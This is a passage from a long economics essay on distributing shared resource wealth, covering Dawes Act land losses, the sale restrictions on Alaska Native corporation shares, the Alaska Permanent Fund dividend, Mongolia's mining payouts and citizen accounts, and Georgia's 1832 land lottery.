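The Burke Act of 1906 went further by allowing the Secretary of the Interior to declare an owner "competent" and give them full title before the 25 years were up. According to HowStuffWorks, officials often did this without the owner's knowledge or consent. Full title also made the land taxable, and an owner who didn't know that taxes were due, or had no cash to pay them, could lose the land to the highest bidder. Congress had weakened the ban twice before the first 25-year period could run out in 1912.

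Native land fell from 138 million acres in 1887 to 48 million in 1934, when allotment ended, according to the Indian Land Tenure Foundation's *Land Tenure History*. Most of this land was lost because the government, after dividing a reservation, declared the leftover land "surplus" and opened it to outsiders. A ban on selling individual parcels would not have prevented that. EBSCO and Rutgers University Libraries both put the surplus land, which often included the most productive land, at 60 million acres, or two-thirds of the total loss.

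That leaves about 30 million acres of the loss. EBSCO puts the land remaining in 1934 higher, at 52 million acres, which would reduce the rest of the loss to 26 million. HowStuffWorks attributes 27 million acres, within this range, to the later laws that made early sales easier. Native owners therefore lost between 33% and 38% of the 78 million acres that the government did not take as surplus, in less than fifty years.

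Only part of this was voluntary. Some owners lost their land over unpaid taxes, and EBSCO describes white buyers who used intimidation or fraud. Others sold for the same reasons as the household in the earlier example. The government had given them land without farming equipment or training, and much of the land was unsuitable for crops. A parcel that a family had no means to farm was worth little to them, but much more to a neighbour who already owned a plough and horses.

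The trust period failed mainly because the people it protected did not control it. Congress and the Interior Department could lift the ban on sales over an owner's objections, and settlers who wanted the land pressured them to do so. It is hard to tell from this case whether a 25-year wait would have worked if the government had kept to it. But many owners sold after their 25 years were over, which suggests that the full wait would have delayed much of the loss rather than prevented it.

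Even where families kept their land, inheritance made it less useful. Suppose an owner dies and leaves 160 acres to four children. Each child inherits a quarter share in the whole parcel rather than 40 acres of their own. If each of them leaves their share to four children, the parcel has 16 owners, and after another generation it has 64. A rent of $640 a year then comes to $10 per owner. The land is also hard to farm or build on, because so many relatives have to agree.

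A ban on sales makes this worse because one heir can't buy out the others. The 1902 law let heirs sell the whole parcel and divide the money, but relatives with little cash could seldom have bought it. Shares in a company cause less trouble. If four children inherit 100 shares, each can own 25, and the company can still manage its land as a single property.

### The extended ban on Native corporation shares

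The Alaska Native Claims Settlement Act of 1971 also began with a waiting period. Congress barred holders from selling their corporation shares for twenty years. In December 1991 they were to receive ordinary shares that anyone could buy.

As the date approached, many Alaska Natives feared that outsiders would buy up the corporations and with them the settlement's 44 million acres. The 1988 amendments that let corporations admit descendants also reversed this rule. Shares now can't be sold unless shareholders with a majority of all the votes in a corporation vote to lift the restriction, so not voting has the same effect as voting against. None of the twelve regional corporations has lifted it.

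The law also bars holders from pledging their shares for a loan and most creditors from seizing them. A court can still transfer shares in a divorce. These rules prevent the kind of forced sale through which many Dawes Act owners lost their land to debts or tax bills.

This protection has drawbacks for shareholders. Calista has recently paid dividends of about $400 a year on 100 shares. If those dividends continued indefinitely, a buyer who discounted future income at 10% a year would pay up to $4,000 for the shares, while a shareholder who discounted it at 40% would accept anything above $1,000. The ban can thus cost a shareholder who urgently needs money as much as $3,000, or more than seven years of dividends. It also prevents someone who has moved to Seattle from exchanging a stake in one Alaskan company for a mix of investments.

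Other losses are harder to estimate. Without a market, shareholders don't know what their shares are worth, and they have no falling share price to show them that outsiders think the managers are doing badly. A low share price in an ordinary company may also attract a buyer who replaces the managers, but in a Native corporation only the shareholders can do this, by electing new directors.

The ban has, however, kept the dividends going to Native people. Calista's payouts have grown so much that anyone who had sold in 1992 would have missed more than half of the payments so far, and buyers would probably have offered little because dividends were low then. But as seen from 1992, the company's later growth was luck. If Calista had done as badly as British Columbia's company, the ban would have kept thousands of people from selling in time.

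The voting rule addresses the danger in the village example better than a ban that officials control. Shareholders decide together whether to open the company to outside buyers, so nobody has to sell for fear that others will. No cabinet secretary can lift the restriction by declaring an owner competent, as one could during the Dawes Act's trust period. Congress could still change the law, but it would have to confront the corporations to do so.

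### Choosing a rule

Governments have several rules to choose from, and people have found or could easily find a way round each of them:

| Rule | What it is meant to prevent | How people evade it |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting period | Sales before holders know what they have | A holder takes cash now and signs a contract to deliver the share later |
| Permanent ban | Any sale | A holder sells the dividends or the vote but keeps the share, or disguises a sale as a gift |
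| Ban on pledging | Loss of a share through an unpaid loan | A lender makes an unsecured loan and has the dividends paid into an account he controls |
| State buyback | Desperate sales at very low prices | A dealer buys cheaply from people in a hurry and resells to the state |
| Cap on holdings | Control by a few owners | A buyer uses nominees, people who hold shares in their own names on his behalf |

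A waiting period works best for a claim that pays out on a fixed date. After three years, the claim that pays 100 in year five is only two years from payment. Its value to the household that discounts at 40% has risen from 19 to 51, so the household would refuse most of the offers it would have accepted at the start. The buyer's valuation rises only from 62 to 83.

Waiting helps less when a share pays a steady dividend. If it pays 6 a year indefinitely, the household values it at 15 and the buyer at 60, and neither value will have changed in ten years. Waiting can still help if holders learn what the share pays or more buyers appear in the meantime.

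The way the waiting period ends also affects the price. If all 1,000 claims become saleable on the same day and buyers have 25,000 to spend, the average price can't exceed 25. If 200 become saleable each year and buyers have 25,000 every year, they can pay the full 62 for each, and competition may bring the price close to that. The only extra work for the government is keeping track of the staggered release.

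Courts can discourage early contracts by refusing to enforce them, but sellers who sign them anyway get a lower price. A buyer who would pay 62 for a secure claim would pay at most 31 if he thought the seller had an even chance of keeping it. A ban that people widely evade can therefore hurt the households it was meant to protect.

A ban on pledging claims as collateral achieves little unless holders are also forbidden to sell, since a household that may sell its claim for 25 has no need to borrow against it. More importantly, a ban on sales does almost nothing if pledging remains legal. The household could borrow 25, fail to repay, and let the lender keep the claim, which amounts to a sale at 25. The Burke Act suggests that claims should also be protected from seizure for unpaid taxes, since a tax collector can force a sale just as a lender can.

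**A state buyback** relies on the government's ability to borrow cheaply. A government that can borrow at 5% values the claim at about 78. It could offer every holder 50, much more than the first household would get from a lone trader, and still expect to come out ahead. It could then give the claims to people born after the cutoff date. But up to 1,000 households could ask for a total of 50,000 soon after the handover, when the government may have the least money. Officials also have to set the price. If it is too low, holders will sell privately, and if it is too high, the best-informed holders will sell their worst assets to the state. A later government might also keep the shares or sell them to its friends.

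**A cap on holdings** leaves people free to sell and limits only who can buy. Buyers could have evaded British Columbia's cap by using nominees, because the company could assume, to save work, that anyone with 20,000 shares or fewer was acting alone. There were about 84 million registered shares, so a buyer who wanted a tenth of the votes could have used some 420 nominees with 20,000 shares each. The law forbade this, but the board could demand a sworn account of who really owned the shares only if it already suspected something. Bennett replied to such worries that no law could guarantee that nobody would drive at over 100 miles an hour.

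Ownership can become quite concentrated even if everyone obeys a cap. With a limit of 1%, a hundred investors can own a company that once had 2 million owners. A cap can also protect bad managers by keeping out any owner large enough to remove them, which was part of the problem with the 20% limit on Czech funds. A cap may bring in more buyers by stopping one of them from buying everything, but it does not otherwise help the household that sells for 20.

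### Whether a ban is justified

People who put individual freedom first object that a ban stops a trade that both sides want. The household with a debt at 40% interest knows its own situation better than a legislature does. A ban leaves it with a claim it can't use and a debt that grows every year. Bennett made a version of this argument when he said that politicians who claimed to speak for working people did not think those people smart enough to make their own investments.

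The Dawes Act supports this objection because it shows that a government with the power to judge whether people can handle their property may use that power against them. Rutgers University Libraries recounts that the act's 25-year ban on sales rested on the view that Native owners were "incompetent" to manage their land. The Burke Act then let officials declare the same people competent when settlers wanted to buy.

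The best reason to restrict sales is that a sale can harm people who took no part in it, even if every seller is competent. If 501 villagers sell to a buyer who diverts most of the mine's profit, the other 499 lose $400 each a year, or about $200,000 a year in total. The sellers have no reason to take this loss into account. A small group of owners may also gain enough influence over the government to change laws in its favour, and taxpayers may have to support people who sold and spent the money. Supporting them would cost much more if wages had collapsed.

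This answer is a convincing reason for some restriction, but much of the harm comes from control rather than the sale itself. A cap on votes and a strict ban on self-dealing would protect the 499 villagers while letting their neighbours sell. A country with honest courts and a capable regulator should probably try those measures first. In a country with neither, such as Russia or the Czech Republic in the 1990s, a ban on sales may be the only protection officials can enforce, because refusing to record a transfer takes much less skill than uncovering a crooked deal.

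Whether a ban on sales makes sense also depends on the size of the share. It would have made little sense to forbid British Columbians to sell $30 of stock. The case for a ban is much stronger if people will depend on the asset for life, which is why some proposals for dividing resources in space would make each person's claim inalienable. Even then, a government could let people sell part of their share. If a villager could sell only half of her $10,000 share, she could pay a $3,000 medical bill and still have an income of $300 a year.

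Letting shareholders vote on whether to keep the ban, as Alaska Natives can, partly answers the objection. But a majority who may not need money could still prevent shareholders who do from selling. The corporation could offer to buy those shareholders' shares at an independently appraised price, which would let them cash out without giving an outsider any control.

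## Keeping the asset in common and paying a dividend: Alaska and Mongolia

Rules on sale matter only where people own something they could sell. Alaska residents receive a yearly payment from the returns of the state's oil fund but own no shares in it, so they have nothing to sell, pledge or leave to their children. Mongolia has tried several arrangements since 1991, including vouchers, shares in a coal company, monthly cash and, since 2024, a wealth fund with an account for every citizen.

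### How the Alaska fund takes in money and pays it out

In 1969 a single sale of drilling leases on the North Slope brought Alaska $900 million, more than the state's annual budget. Kaznacheev (2026), in *From Oil Wells to Citizens’ Wealth*, a working paper for the libertarian Cato Institute, writes that within a few years Alaska's government was spending more per head than any other state's. Governor Jay Hammond wanted to keep politicians from spending some of the later oil money. In 1976 voters amended the state constitution to create the Alaska Permanent Fund.

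The amendment requires the state to deposit at least 25% of its mineral royalties, lease payments and bonuses (sums that companies pay upfront for the right to drill) in the fund. It does not cover taxes on oil production. The legislature may not spend the deposited money, known as the principal, which a separate state corporation invests around the world. According to Kaznacheev, the fund has grown from $734,000 in 1977 to over $80 billion today. That is about $108,000 for each of Alaska's roughly 740,000 residents.

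The constitution protects the fund's income much less than its principal. Realized earnings collect in an account called the earnings reserve, which legislators can spend by a simple majority.

After the U.S. Supreme Court rejected payments based on length of residence, Alaska paid every eligible resident a flat $1,000 in 1982. From 1983 the state added up the fund's net income over the last five years, took 21% of the total, and set aside half of that for dividends. In 2015 the five-year total was about $13.1 billion, so 21% came to $2.75 billion, and half of that was about $1.37 billion. After deductions for running costs and some other state programmes, about 645,000 people received $2,072 each.

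Twenty-one percent of the fund's five-year income is about one average year's income, and residents got roughly half of that. Averaging made the payments steadier but slower to reflect the fund's results. The fund's losses in the 2009 financial year stayed in the five-year total until 2013, when the dividend was $900. When they dropped out in 2014, the dividend more than doubled to $1,884.

To qualify, a person must have lived in Alaska for the whole of the previous calendar year and intend to stay. Parents can apply for a child born at any time in that year, so a baby born in December 2025 could receive the 2026 payment. People who move away stop qualifying, except for students, soldiers and some others who are away temporarily.

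New residents therefore don't have to wait long to qualify. They slightly reduce each year's payment but, unlike new shareholders in an Alaska Native corporation, don't gain a lasting claim. But a woman who works in Anchorage for forty years and then retires to Arizona stops receiving the dividend.

The payments have varied a good deal, as these selected years show:

| Year | Payment per person | How the state arrived at it |
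|---|---|---|
| 1982 | $1,000 | Flat sum |
| 1984 | $331 | Formula |
| 2000 | $1,964 | Formula, after a stock market boom |
| 2008 | $3,269 | Formula, plus $1,200 for energy costs |
| 2012 | $878 | Formula, after the financial crisis |
| 2015 | $2,072 | Formula, for the last time |
| 2016 | $1,022 | Governor's veto |
| 2020 | $992 | Legislature's budget |
| 2022 | $3,284 | Legislature's budget, including $662 for energy costs |
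| 2025 | $1,000 | Legislature's budget |
| 2026 | $1,200 | Budget deal, including $200 for energy costs |

### From a formula to a yearly bargain

The price of oil fell from over $100 a barrel in mid-2014 to under $30 in early 2016. Alaska had no income tax or statewide sales tax, and it was soon running deficits of more than $3 billion a year. The legislature still set aside about $1.36 billion for the 2016 dividend. Governor Bill Walker vetoed roughly half of it, so residents received $1,022 instead of about $2,050.

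State senator Bill Wielechowski and two former legislators sued, arguing that the dividend law transferred the money automatically and left the governor nothing to veto. Alaska's constitution generally forbids the legislature to reserve revenue for a particular purpose in advance, but the 1976 amendment made an exception for the Permanent Fund. The two sides disagreed about whether the exception covered payments out of the fund as well as deposits into it. In *Wielechowski v. State* (2017), the Alaska Supreme Court held that it did not cover dividends. Dividends therefore need an appropriation every year, just as schools and roads do, and the governor can veto it.

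Politicians followed the formula for more than thirty years because oil revenue paid for almost everything else. Kaznacheev instead describes it as a safeguard that lawmakers wrote into statute "to prevent arbitrary adjustment", and he sees a 2018 law as the return of political discretion. But by then a governor had already halved the dividend and the court had upheld his power to do so.

The 2018 law limited how much the state could withdraw from the fund each year, eventually to 5% of its average value over five earlier years. If the average is $76 billion, the state can withdraw up to $3.8 billion. The money goes into the budget, where legislators divide it between dividends and services. They left the old dividend formula in the law but were not required to follow it, and they didn't agree on a new one.

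The amount has caused an argument every spring since then. In 2021 Governor Mike Dunleavy proposed $2,350 and budget negotiators settled on $1,100, according to Alaska Public Media (2021). In 2024 negotiators chose a dividend of roughly $1,360, or 25% of the withdrawal, according to Alaska Public Media's *Alaska lawmakers settle on roughly $1,650 PFD, energy relief amount* (2024). The whole withdrawal was therefore worth about $5,440 per recipient. The final payment that year was $1,702, made up of a $1,403.83 dividend and $298.17 in energy relief, according to Juneau Empire's *This year’s Permanent Fund Dividend is $1,702*.

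In 2025 a committee of both chambers chose a dividend of $1,000 over the House's estimated $1,400. Adjusted for inflation, this was the lowest dividend since payments began, according to the Juneau Empire. The old formula would have paid about $3,800, at a cost of about $2.4 billion. Lawmakers widely consider that formula unaffordable, according to Fortune (2025).

The Alaska House first passed a $1,500 dividend for 2026 by a vote of 21 to 19 (KTOO, *Alaska House passes budget with $1,500 Permanent Fund dividend*, 2026). Negotiators cut it to $1,000 and added $200 in energy relief. The war between the United States and Iran had raised oil prices and the state's revenue, and the extra $200 was meant to share this gain, according to the local radio station KSTK (2026). The payments were part of a $12.8 billion spending plan (Miami Herald, *Alaska House approves operating budget, setting up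 final Senate vote*).

Alaska's 2025 dividend was low even though the fund was near its highest value ever, because the fund's returns now have to pay for services that oil revenue once covered. The yearly withdrawal from the fund supplies more than half of the state's unrestricted revenue. Kaznacheev links the low dividend to the long decline in oil production, but that decline is only an indirect cause.

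Cutting the dividend to balance the budget hits poorer Alaskans hardest, because everyone loses the same amount. A $1,000 cut takes 5% of a $20,000 income but only 0.5% of a $200,000 income. An income tax would take much more from the person with the higher income. Defenders of the cuts can reply that poorer Alaskans also depend on the schools and health care the money pays for. But the state faces such a stark choice between dividends and services partly because it has not brought back the income tax it abolished in 1980.

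### What the dividend did for Alaskans

*The Labor Market Impacts of Universal and Permanent Cash Transfers* (Jones and Marinescu, 2022) found that Alaska's dividend did not change the share of people with a job, despite the common worry that unconditional payments will make people stop working. Part-time work rose by 1.8 percentage points, or about 17%. The paper compared Alaska up to 2014 with a "synthetic" Alaska, a weighted mix of other states whose employment had followed a similar path before 1982.

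They explain this as two effects cancelling out. The dividend lets some people work less, but residents also spend it in shops and restaurants, which then hire more staff. In support of this, employment looked weaker in industries that sell mainly outside Alaska and so gain little from local spending.

The result is useful but limited. The comparison had only about five years of data from before the first dividend, and those years came right after the oil pipeline was built, when Alaska was hard to match with other states. Alaska had also just abolished its income tax and was spending heavily from oil revenue. Both would have raised employment, which could hide a small loss of jobs from the dividend. And a payment of $1,000 or $2,000 a year can't show what people would do if they received enough to live on.

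Another question is whether people use the money sensibly. Kaznacheev cites surveys in which most Alaskans said they saved their dividends, paid off debts or spent them on education. Kueng (2018), in *Excess Sensitivity of High-Income Consumers*, had better evidence, because he used transaction records from a personal finance service that showed what people bought. On average, people increased their spending on services and everyday goods by about 25 cents for each dollar they received, within three months of the payment.

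High-income households reacted most, spending more than half the payment, even though they had plenty of cash and could have spent the same money earlier. Poorer households spent a smaller share straight away. Users of a finance app are not typical Alaskans, but the finding counts against the idea that poor people waste such payments. It also suggests that well-off people see the dividend as a treat, probably because it is too small for them to bother planning around.

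Berman and Reamey (2016), in *Permanent Fund Dividends and Poverty in Alaska*, estimated that the dividend had kept 15,000 to 25,000 people, or 2–3% of the population, above the poverty line since 1990. Because surveys miss many of the dividends paid to children, they calculated how much each family should have received, then counted how many people would be poor without it. The estimate assumes that people would have earned just as much without the dividend, and it doesn't consider what else the state could have done with the money.

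In a later study of rural Alaska Natives, Berman (2018) found that the dividend had reduced poverty substantially but that the effect was shrinking. Smaller payments must have weakened the effect further. In 2015 a family of four received $8,288, or 27% of the federal poverty guideline for Alaska. In 2025 a family of four received $4,000, or 10%.

In *Can an oil-rich economy reduce its income inequality?*, Kozminski and Baek (2017) tracked Alaska's dividends and income inequality from year to year and found that larger dividends were associated with more inequality in both the short and the long run.

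An equal payment should reduce inequality. Economists often measure inequality with the Gini index, which is 0 if everyone has the same income and 1 if one person has everything. If the average income is m and everyone receives an extra amount d, a Gini of G falls to G × m/(m + d). With an average income of $40,000 and a dividend of $1,600, a Gini of 0.42 would fall to about 0.40. Inequality would rise only if changes in people's other income more than offset this, for example because the rich invested their dividends and the poor worked less.

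That is possible, but a simpler explanation is that dividends under the old formula were largest after good years for the stock market, which also raise the incomes of the rich. In a study of one state over a few decades, this pattern can easily look like an effect of the dividend. The arithmetic of equal payments is a better guide, though it implies only a small reduction in inequality.

### Testing the favourable account

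Kaznacheev calls Alaska "one of the most successful experiments in resource governance". He points out that its population and output per person have both roughly doubled in fifty years, that it has no income tax, and that it is the eighth most equal US state.

These facts are weak evidence about the dividend's effects. Output per person in the United States more than doubled over the same period. People moved to Alaska in large numbers for the pipeline and the oil jobs, but its population has barely grown since about 2013, despite the dividend. The same oil money also allowed the state to abolish its income tax two years before the first payment. The Gini calculation suggests that the dividend reduces inequality by a few percent.

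He also argues that a payment everyone notices gives people a reason to watch over the fund, and that any politician who wants to divert the money must explain why a programme is worth more than the dividend. There is some evidence for this. In an advisory vote in 1999, more than 80% of voters rejected a plan to use some of the fund's earnings for government. Walker gave up his campaign for re-election in 2018, and Dunleavy won after promising full dividends.

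But Dunleavy could not deliver them, and legislators have continued to pay far less than the formula would. The dividend seems to have made the fund hard to raid while oil revenue was plentiful, but much less so once voters had to choose between dividends, services and taxes. The constitution protects the principal whether or not anyone receives a dividend.

Kaznacheev claims more broadly that dividends could partly make up for weak institutions in badly governed countries. Alaska isn't evidence for this, because it had reliable courts and secure property rights before it had a fund. In earlier work, he identified such institutions as the main reason some countries prosper from oil and others don't. Mongolia is a harder test, since it was building its institutions while distributing its mineral wealth. He mentions it only briefly and calls the results "uneven".

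### Mongolia's promises before the mines earned

Mongolia began with a one-time equal-share distribution. In 1991 the government offered every citizen vouchers with a face value of 10,000 tugrik. People could sell the vouchers for small businesses and livestock, but not the ones for shares in large state companies. The shares became freely tradable in 1995.

The second round came during a mining boom. Before the 2008 election, one of the two main parties promised every citizen 1 million tugrik from the country's minerals, and the other promised 1.5 million. Mongolia had two huge deposits, the Tavan Tolgoi coalfield and the Oyu Tolgoi copper and gold mine, but neither was yet earning nearly enough to fund these promises.

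Mongolia's government set up a Human Development Fund in 2009 and began paying cash the following year. From 2011 until mid-2012, each citizen got 21,000 tugrik a month, or about $17. Payments to 2.8 million people came to roughly 700 billion tugrik a year, around 5% of the country's output.

Much of this money came from advances on future mining revenue. In 2011 the state coal company, Erdenes Tavan Tolgoi, took a $250 million advance from the Chinese company Chalco and agreed to repay it in coal. Under such a deal, the company has to deliver more coal when prices fall. Repaying $250 million takes about 3.6 million tonnes at $70 a tonne, but 5 million at $50. Coal prices did fall, and the company and Chalco were soon in dispute over the terms.

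The state also gave citizens equal holdings in Erdenes Tavan Tolgoi from 2011. A full holding is 1,072 shares, a figure also found in the Mongolian Mining Journal, where an interviewee calls them "dividend shares". The government planned to list the company on a stock exchange within about a year. It repeatedly postponed the listing, so the shares had no market price and were hard to sell. For years the company also paid no dividends.

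Shortly before the June 2012 election, the government offered to buy back the shares it had just given away, in effect with borrowed money. It valued a full holding at 1 million tugrik, or about $750, the same number of tugrik that one party had promised in 2008. The price was not based on a market or on the company's profits.

The buyback also left people with different holdings, and some with none. This began to matter around the end of 2020, when the company finally paid a dividend of about 96,000 tugrik, or a little over $30, for a full holding. People who had sold all their shares got nothing, and neither did children born after the government drew up its list. Mongolia has had about a million births since 2012, so these children are now more than a quarter of its citizens. The sellers had at least received cash, while the children had received neither cash nor shares, but both groups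 could say that the coal belonged to the whole nation.

It is hard to tell whether the sellers made a mistake. The tugrik has lost so much value that $750 is now worth about 2.6 million tugrik. To have done as well as the sellers, someone who kept a full holding needs at least that much in dividends and share value. The company's prospects have improved. It made a profit of 1.5 trillion tugrik in the first nine months of 2026 and plans to list its shares in the first half of 2027, according to МҮОНРТ's *Төрийн өмчит компаниудын ногдол ашгийг иргэдэд хүртээх бодлого үр дүнгээ өгч эхэлж* (2026), a government bulletin carried by the national broadcaster. That would be some sixteen years after the government first gave out the shares.

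The monthly payments ended soon after the 2012 election. Falling commodity prices and heavy borrowing led to a rescue of about $5.5 billion in 2017, organized by the International Monetary Fund. The handouts were only one cause. Adiya notes in *Inside Mongolia's Sovereign Wealth Fund Overhaul* that Mongolia had also raised $1.5 billion for infrastructure in 2012 through its Chinggis Bond.

### An account for every citizen

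In April 2024 parliament tried a design closer to Alaska's. Legalinfo.mn's *Law of Mongolia on National Sovereign Wealth Fund* (2024) sets out three parts:

- The Future Heritage Fund saves for later generations. It gets 65% of the mineral royalties left after payments to two other state funds, and it is supposed to invest abroad.
- The Accumulation Fund is for people alive now. It gets part of the dividends that the state receives from mining companies and records an equal amount in each citizen's account.
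- The Development Fund pays for public projects. In years when the budget is in surplus, it gets half of the extra revenue that comes from unexpectedly high mineral prices.

Mining companies contributed 495.6 billion tugrik to citizens' accounts for 2024. Mongolia's Ministry of Labour and Social Protection divided this among 3,565,966 people, giving each about 139,000 tugrik, or $40, according to the ministry's *MNT 131 billion Allocated to Citizens’ Individual Savings Accounts*. Citizens can check their balance online and use it for health, education and housing (the ministry's *Every Citizen in Mongolia Now Has an Accumulation Account*).

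The accounts include the children whom the coal shares left out. However, an account only records what the state has allotted to someone. The cash stays in a government account at the central bank, and citizens can't withdraw it for other purposes. They have less control than Alaskans, who can spend their dividend as they like, and they don't own a share that would pay them again next year.

In the March 2025 policy brief *Law on the National Sovereign Wealth Fund and Its Implementation*, Surenkhuu found little to stop politicians from spending the money. Ministries ran the Accumulation and Development Funds directly, without independent boards. In 2024 the government put 500 billion tugrik into the Accumulation Fund, and the money helped finance housing loans. The Future Heritage Fund held almost 4 trillion tugrik at the end of that year but had invested none of it abroad, although its law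 dates from 2016. Surenkhuu compares it to the old Human Development Fund, and one international ranking put it 99th out of 100 sovereign wealth funds.

Mongolia has a reasonable case for not investing abroad, because it pays more to borrow than it could safely earn on foreign markets. If it borrows 100 at 8% while it has 100 invested at 5%, it loses 3 a year and would do better to pay off the debt. But a government can easily spend money it keeps at home, as Mongolia's has done. Repaying debt would at least have made the savings harder to spend.

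Adiya reports that the latest overhaul of the fund aims for 10 million tugrik (about $2,800) per person by 2030. For the 3.57 million account holders, that comes to almost 36 trillion tugrik, nearly twice what the then prime minister forecast at the end of 2024. He expected the Accumulation Fund to reach 18 to 20 trillion by 2030, and only if the government completed its fourteen largest projects.

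Mongolia's government expects the Oyu Tolgoi mine to pay the state its first dividend, 3 trillion tugrik, in 2027. The mine's owners have confirmed in a letter that they discussed a dividend for that year, according to МҮОНРТ's *Оюу Толгой” ХХК 2027 оноос ногдол ашиг олгоно гэдгээ захидлаар мэдэгдлээ* (2026). The state has not yet received the money, and the final amount depends on the mine's accounts for 2026.

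The government at first intended to put 1 trillion into citizens' accounts and spend 2 trillion on power plants, heating and education, according to the news site Shuud.mn's *ЕРӨНХИЙЛӨГЧ У.ХҮРЭЛСҮХ ОДОО ЯАХ БОЛ?* (2026). This split may come from an ambiguity in the 2024 law. All the state's dividends from a mining company go to the Accumulation Fund if the state owns up to 34% of the company, but only part of them do if it owns 34% or more. Mongolia owns exactly 34% of Oyu Tolgoi, so both rules seem to apply. Citizens' accounts would get the full 3 trillion under the first rule and about 1 trillion under the second, if the second means 34% of the state's dividends.

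More than 100,000 people then signed a petition for the whole dividend to be paid in cash. President Khurelsukh backed them on 3 November, telling ministers that the money should go to every citizen as it came in, according to Sonin.mn's *Ерөнхийлөгч У.Хүрэлсүх* (2026). On 3 December two parliamentary committees asked the government to propose a one-off law for this. Shuud.mn's *Оюу толгой"-н ногдол ашгийг иргэдэд хүртээхийн тулд хуулиа өөрчлөх шаардлагатай* (2026) gives the petitioners' estimate of 857,000 tugrik per person, or about $250.

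Shuud.mn also notes that a presidential election is due on 25 February and suspects that the ruling party wants to campaign on the payment. A deputy governor of the central bank expects the payment to raise inflation by 1 to 1.8 percentage points in late 2027, while other economists fear 3 to 4 points. If prices rise by an extra 3%, someone who spends 10 million tugrik a year would pay 300,000 more for the same things, which would cancel about a third of the payment.

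The plan still improves on 2010 in one way if the government waits for the dividend, as the president suggested, because it will then be handing out money that a mine has already earned. But politicians are again promising a specific sum before an election and before they have the money. If Oyu Tolgoi pays only 2 trillion tugrik, each person's share falls to about 570,000, and the government will be under pressure to borrow the difference.

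### Distributing before or after an asset earns

The village of 1,000 people can show what an early promise costs. Suppose its mine will open in three years and the council expects it to earn $600,000 a year. The council starts paying everyone $600 a year now, with money borrowed at 10%. By the time the mine opens, the council owes almost $2.2 million, and interest takes $218,000 a year. If the mine earns as much as expected, each villager can get only about $380 a year. If it earns half as much, each can get about $80. In both cases, the council still hasn't repaid any of the debt.

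A council that waits for the mine's revenue can pay $600 or $300 a year, depending on how much comes in, and never owes anything. But an elderly villager may die before the first payment, and a family in debt at 40% interest would gain a great deal from $600 now. Mongolia's handouts reached every household during the boom, when many were still poor. A government that expects its people to be much richer in future has a legitimate reason to pay some of the money early. It should be fairly sure of the revenue, though, whereas Mongolia was relying on two unfinished mines and the price of coal.

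Unlike cash, shares can be handed out early without putting the government into debt. If the mine earns less than expected, the shareholders get less. Mongolia lost this advantage when it set a price of 1 million tugrik for a holding and offered to pay it.

Assigning shares early can also protect the public from insiders. In Russia, managers and workers secured their claims before citizens came to bid with their vouchers, and what remained was worth little. Kaznacheev similarly argues that new oil states find it hard to redirect revenue once it flows into the general budget. It therefore makes sense to settle ownership before an asset earns anything, and to pay out cash only afterwards. Alaska did roughly this. Voters created the fund in 1976, a year before oil began to flow through the pipeline, and residents got their first payment in 1982.

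Alaska's method also avoids two common problems with giving people shares, because nobody can sell their stake cheaply and children qualify for dividends almost as soon as they are born. The constitution keeps politicians from spending the principal, which has survived fifty years and several oil price collapses, but it doesn't guarantee anyone a payment. Shareholders in a private company also depend on its board for dividends, but they own part of whatever it keeps, whereas an Alaskan who leaves the state loses any benefit from dividends that the legislature held back.

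Dunleavy and some legislators have wanted to close this gap by writing the dividend into the constitution. If the constitution guaranteed residents half of a $3.8 billion withdrawal, each would get about $3,000 a year. The state would have almost $1.3 billion less for services than with a $1,000 dividend, and would have to cut spending or bring in new taxes. A guarantee would also prevent future legislatures from reducing the payment, even when they had a good reason to.

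## Judging the result years later

Jones and Marinescu could judge the effects of Alaska's dividend by comparing Alaska with states that paid none. A one-time equal-share distribution is harder to judge because everyone on the list gets the same claim at about the same time, which leaves no similar group without one to compare them with, and because the distribution often happens during other upheavals.

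Some results are easy to count, such as how many people still hold their claims. Showing that the distribution caused a result takes a comparison:

| What to measure | Comparison that would show the cause |
|---|---|
| Share of recipients who still hold a claim | Similar recipients under a different rule on sale |
| Price that sellers got, against later value and dividends | Similar households that kept their claims |
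| Votes that the largest owners control | Similar companies that the state sold for cash or kept |
| Wealth inequality | Similar people who got no claim, or got one later |
| Output | Similar companies outside the pool, before and after the handover |
| Death rates | Similar towns whose main employer changed hands later or more slowly |

The number of people who still hold their shares can mislead without a comparison. Many British Columbians kept their free shares because the shares were worth so little, so a large number of holders is not always a good sign. Estimates of what sellers lost can also mislead if they leave out what the sellers did with the money. Suppose a villager sells her share in the mine for $3,000, and ten years later the share is worth $10,000 and has paid $6,000 in dividends. If she used the $3,000 to buy a truck that earned her $2,000 a year, she made $20,000 over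 the decade, which is more than the $16,000 she would have had from keeping the share.

### Georgia's land lottery of 1832

The cleanest test of whether a single grant changes a family's wealth comes from a lottery rather than an equal division. In 1832 Georgia held a lottery to give away land it was taking from the Cherokee, who still lived there. The Cherokee fought their eviction in court but were expelled in 1838 on the forced march known as the Trail of Tears. Nearly every adult white man in the state entered the lottery, while Native Americans, enslaved people and free people of colour were barred from it.

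Georgia had turned to lotteries after a land fraud in the 1790s, because a public draw was hard to rig. As Bleakley and Ferrie (2012) explain in *Up from Poverty?*, officials put about 85,000 slips with entrants' names in one drum and the same number in a second drum, where a little over 18,000 slips named a parcel of land and the rest were blank. They then drew one slip from each drum at a time. A man whose name came up with a parcel got 160 acres for a fee of $18, and he could sell the land at once without visiting it. An average parcel was worth $464 to $716 in 1850, or roughly three to five years' pay for an unskilled labourer.

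No list of entrants has survived, so Bleakley and Ferrie searched the 1850 census for men who had a child born in Georgia in the three years before the draw and none born elsewhere in that time. They found 14,306 such men and matched 1,758 of them by name to a published list of winners. The two groups had similar ages, birthplaces and literacy, as expected if winners were chosen by chance. Bleakley and Ferrie also matched the winners' list to men whose children were born in South Carolina, who should not have been eligible. The men who matched were no richer than their neighbours.

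In 1850 the men identified as winners were $700 to $750 richer on average than the other men, in a sample whose average wealth was a little over $3,000. The true gain may have been larger, because about 19% of entrants won but Bleakley and Ferrie's matching identified only 12%, which left some winners in the comparison group. They could measure only wealth in real estate and slaves, so part of the gain they measured was ownership of other people.

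The gain was very uneven. At the 25th percentile of wealth, neither winners nor losers had any recorded wealth. The median winner had about $200 more than the median loser, and the gap was more than $500 higher up the distribution. The poorest third of winners were essentially as poor as the poorest third of losers, and inequality was greater among winners than among losers.

An equal grant should narrow relative differences in wealth if people keep it. If a family with $100 and a family with $10,000 each receive $700, the richer family goes from having 100 times as much as the poorer one to having about 13 times as much. But if the poorer family has nothing left of the grant after 18 years and the richer one still has all of it, the ratio is 107, higher than before the grant.

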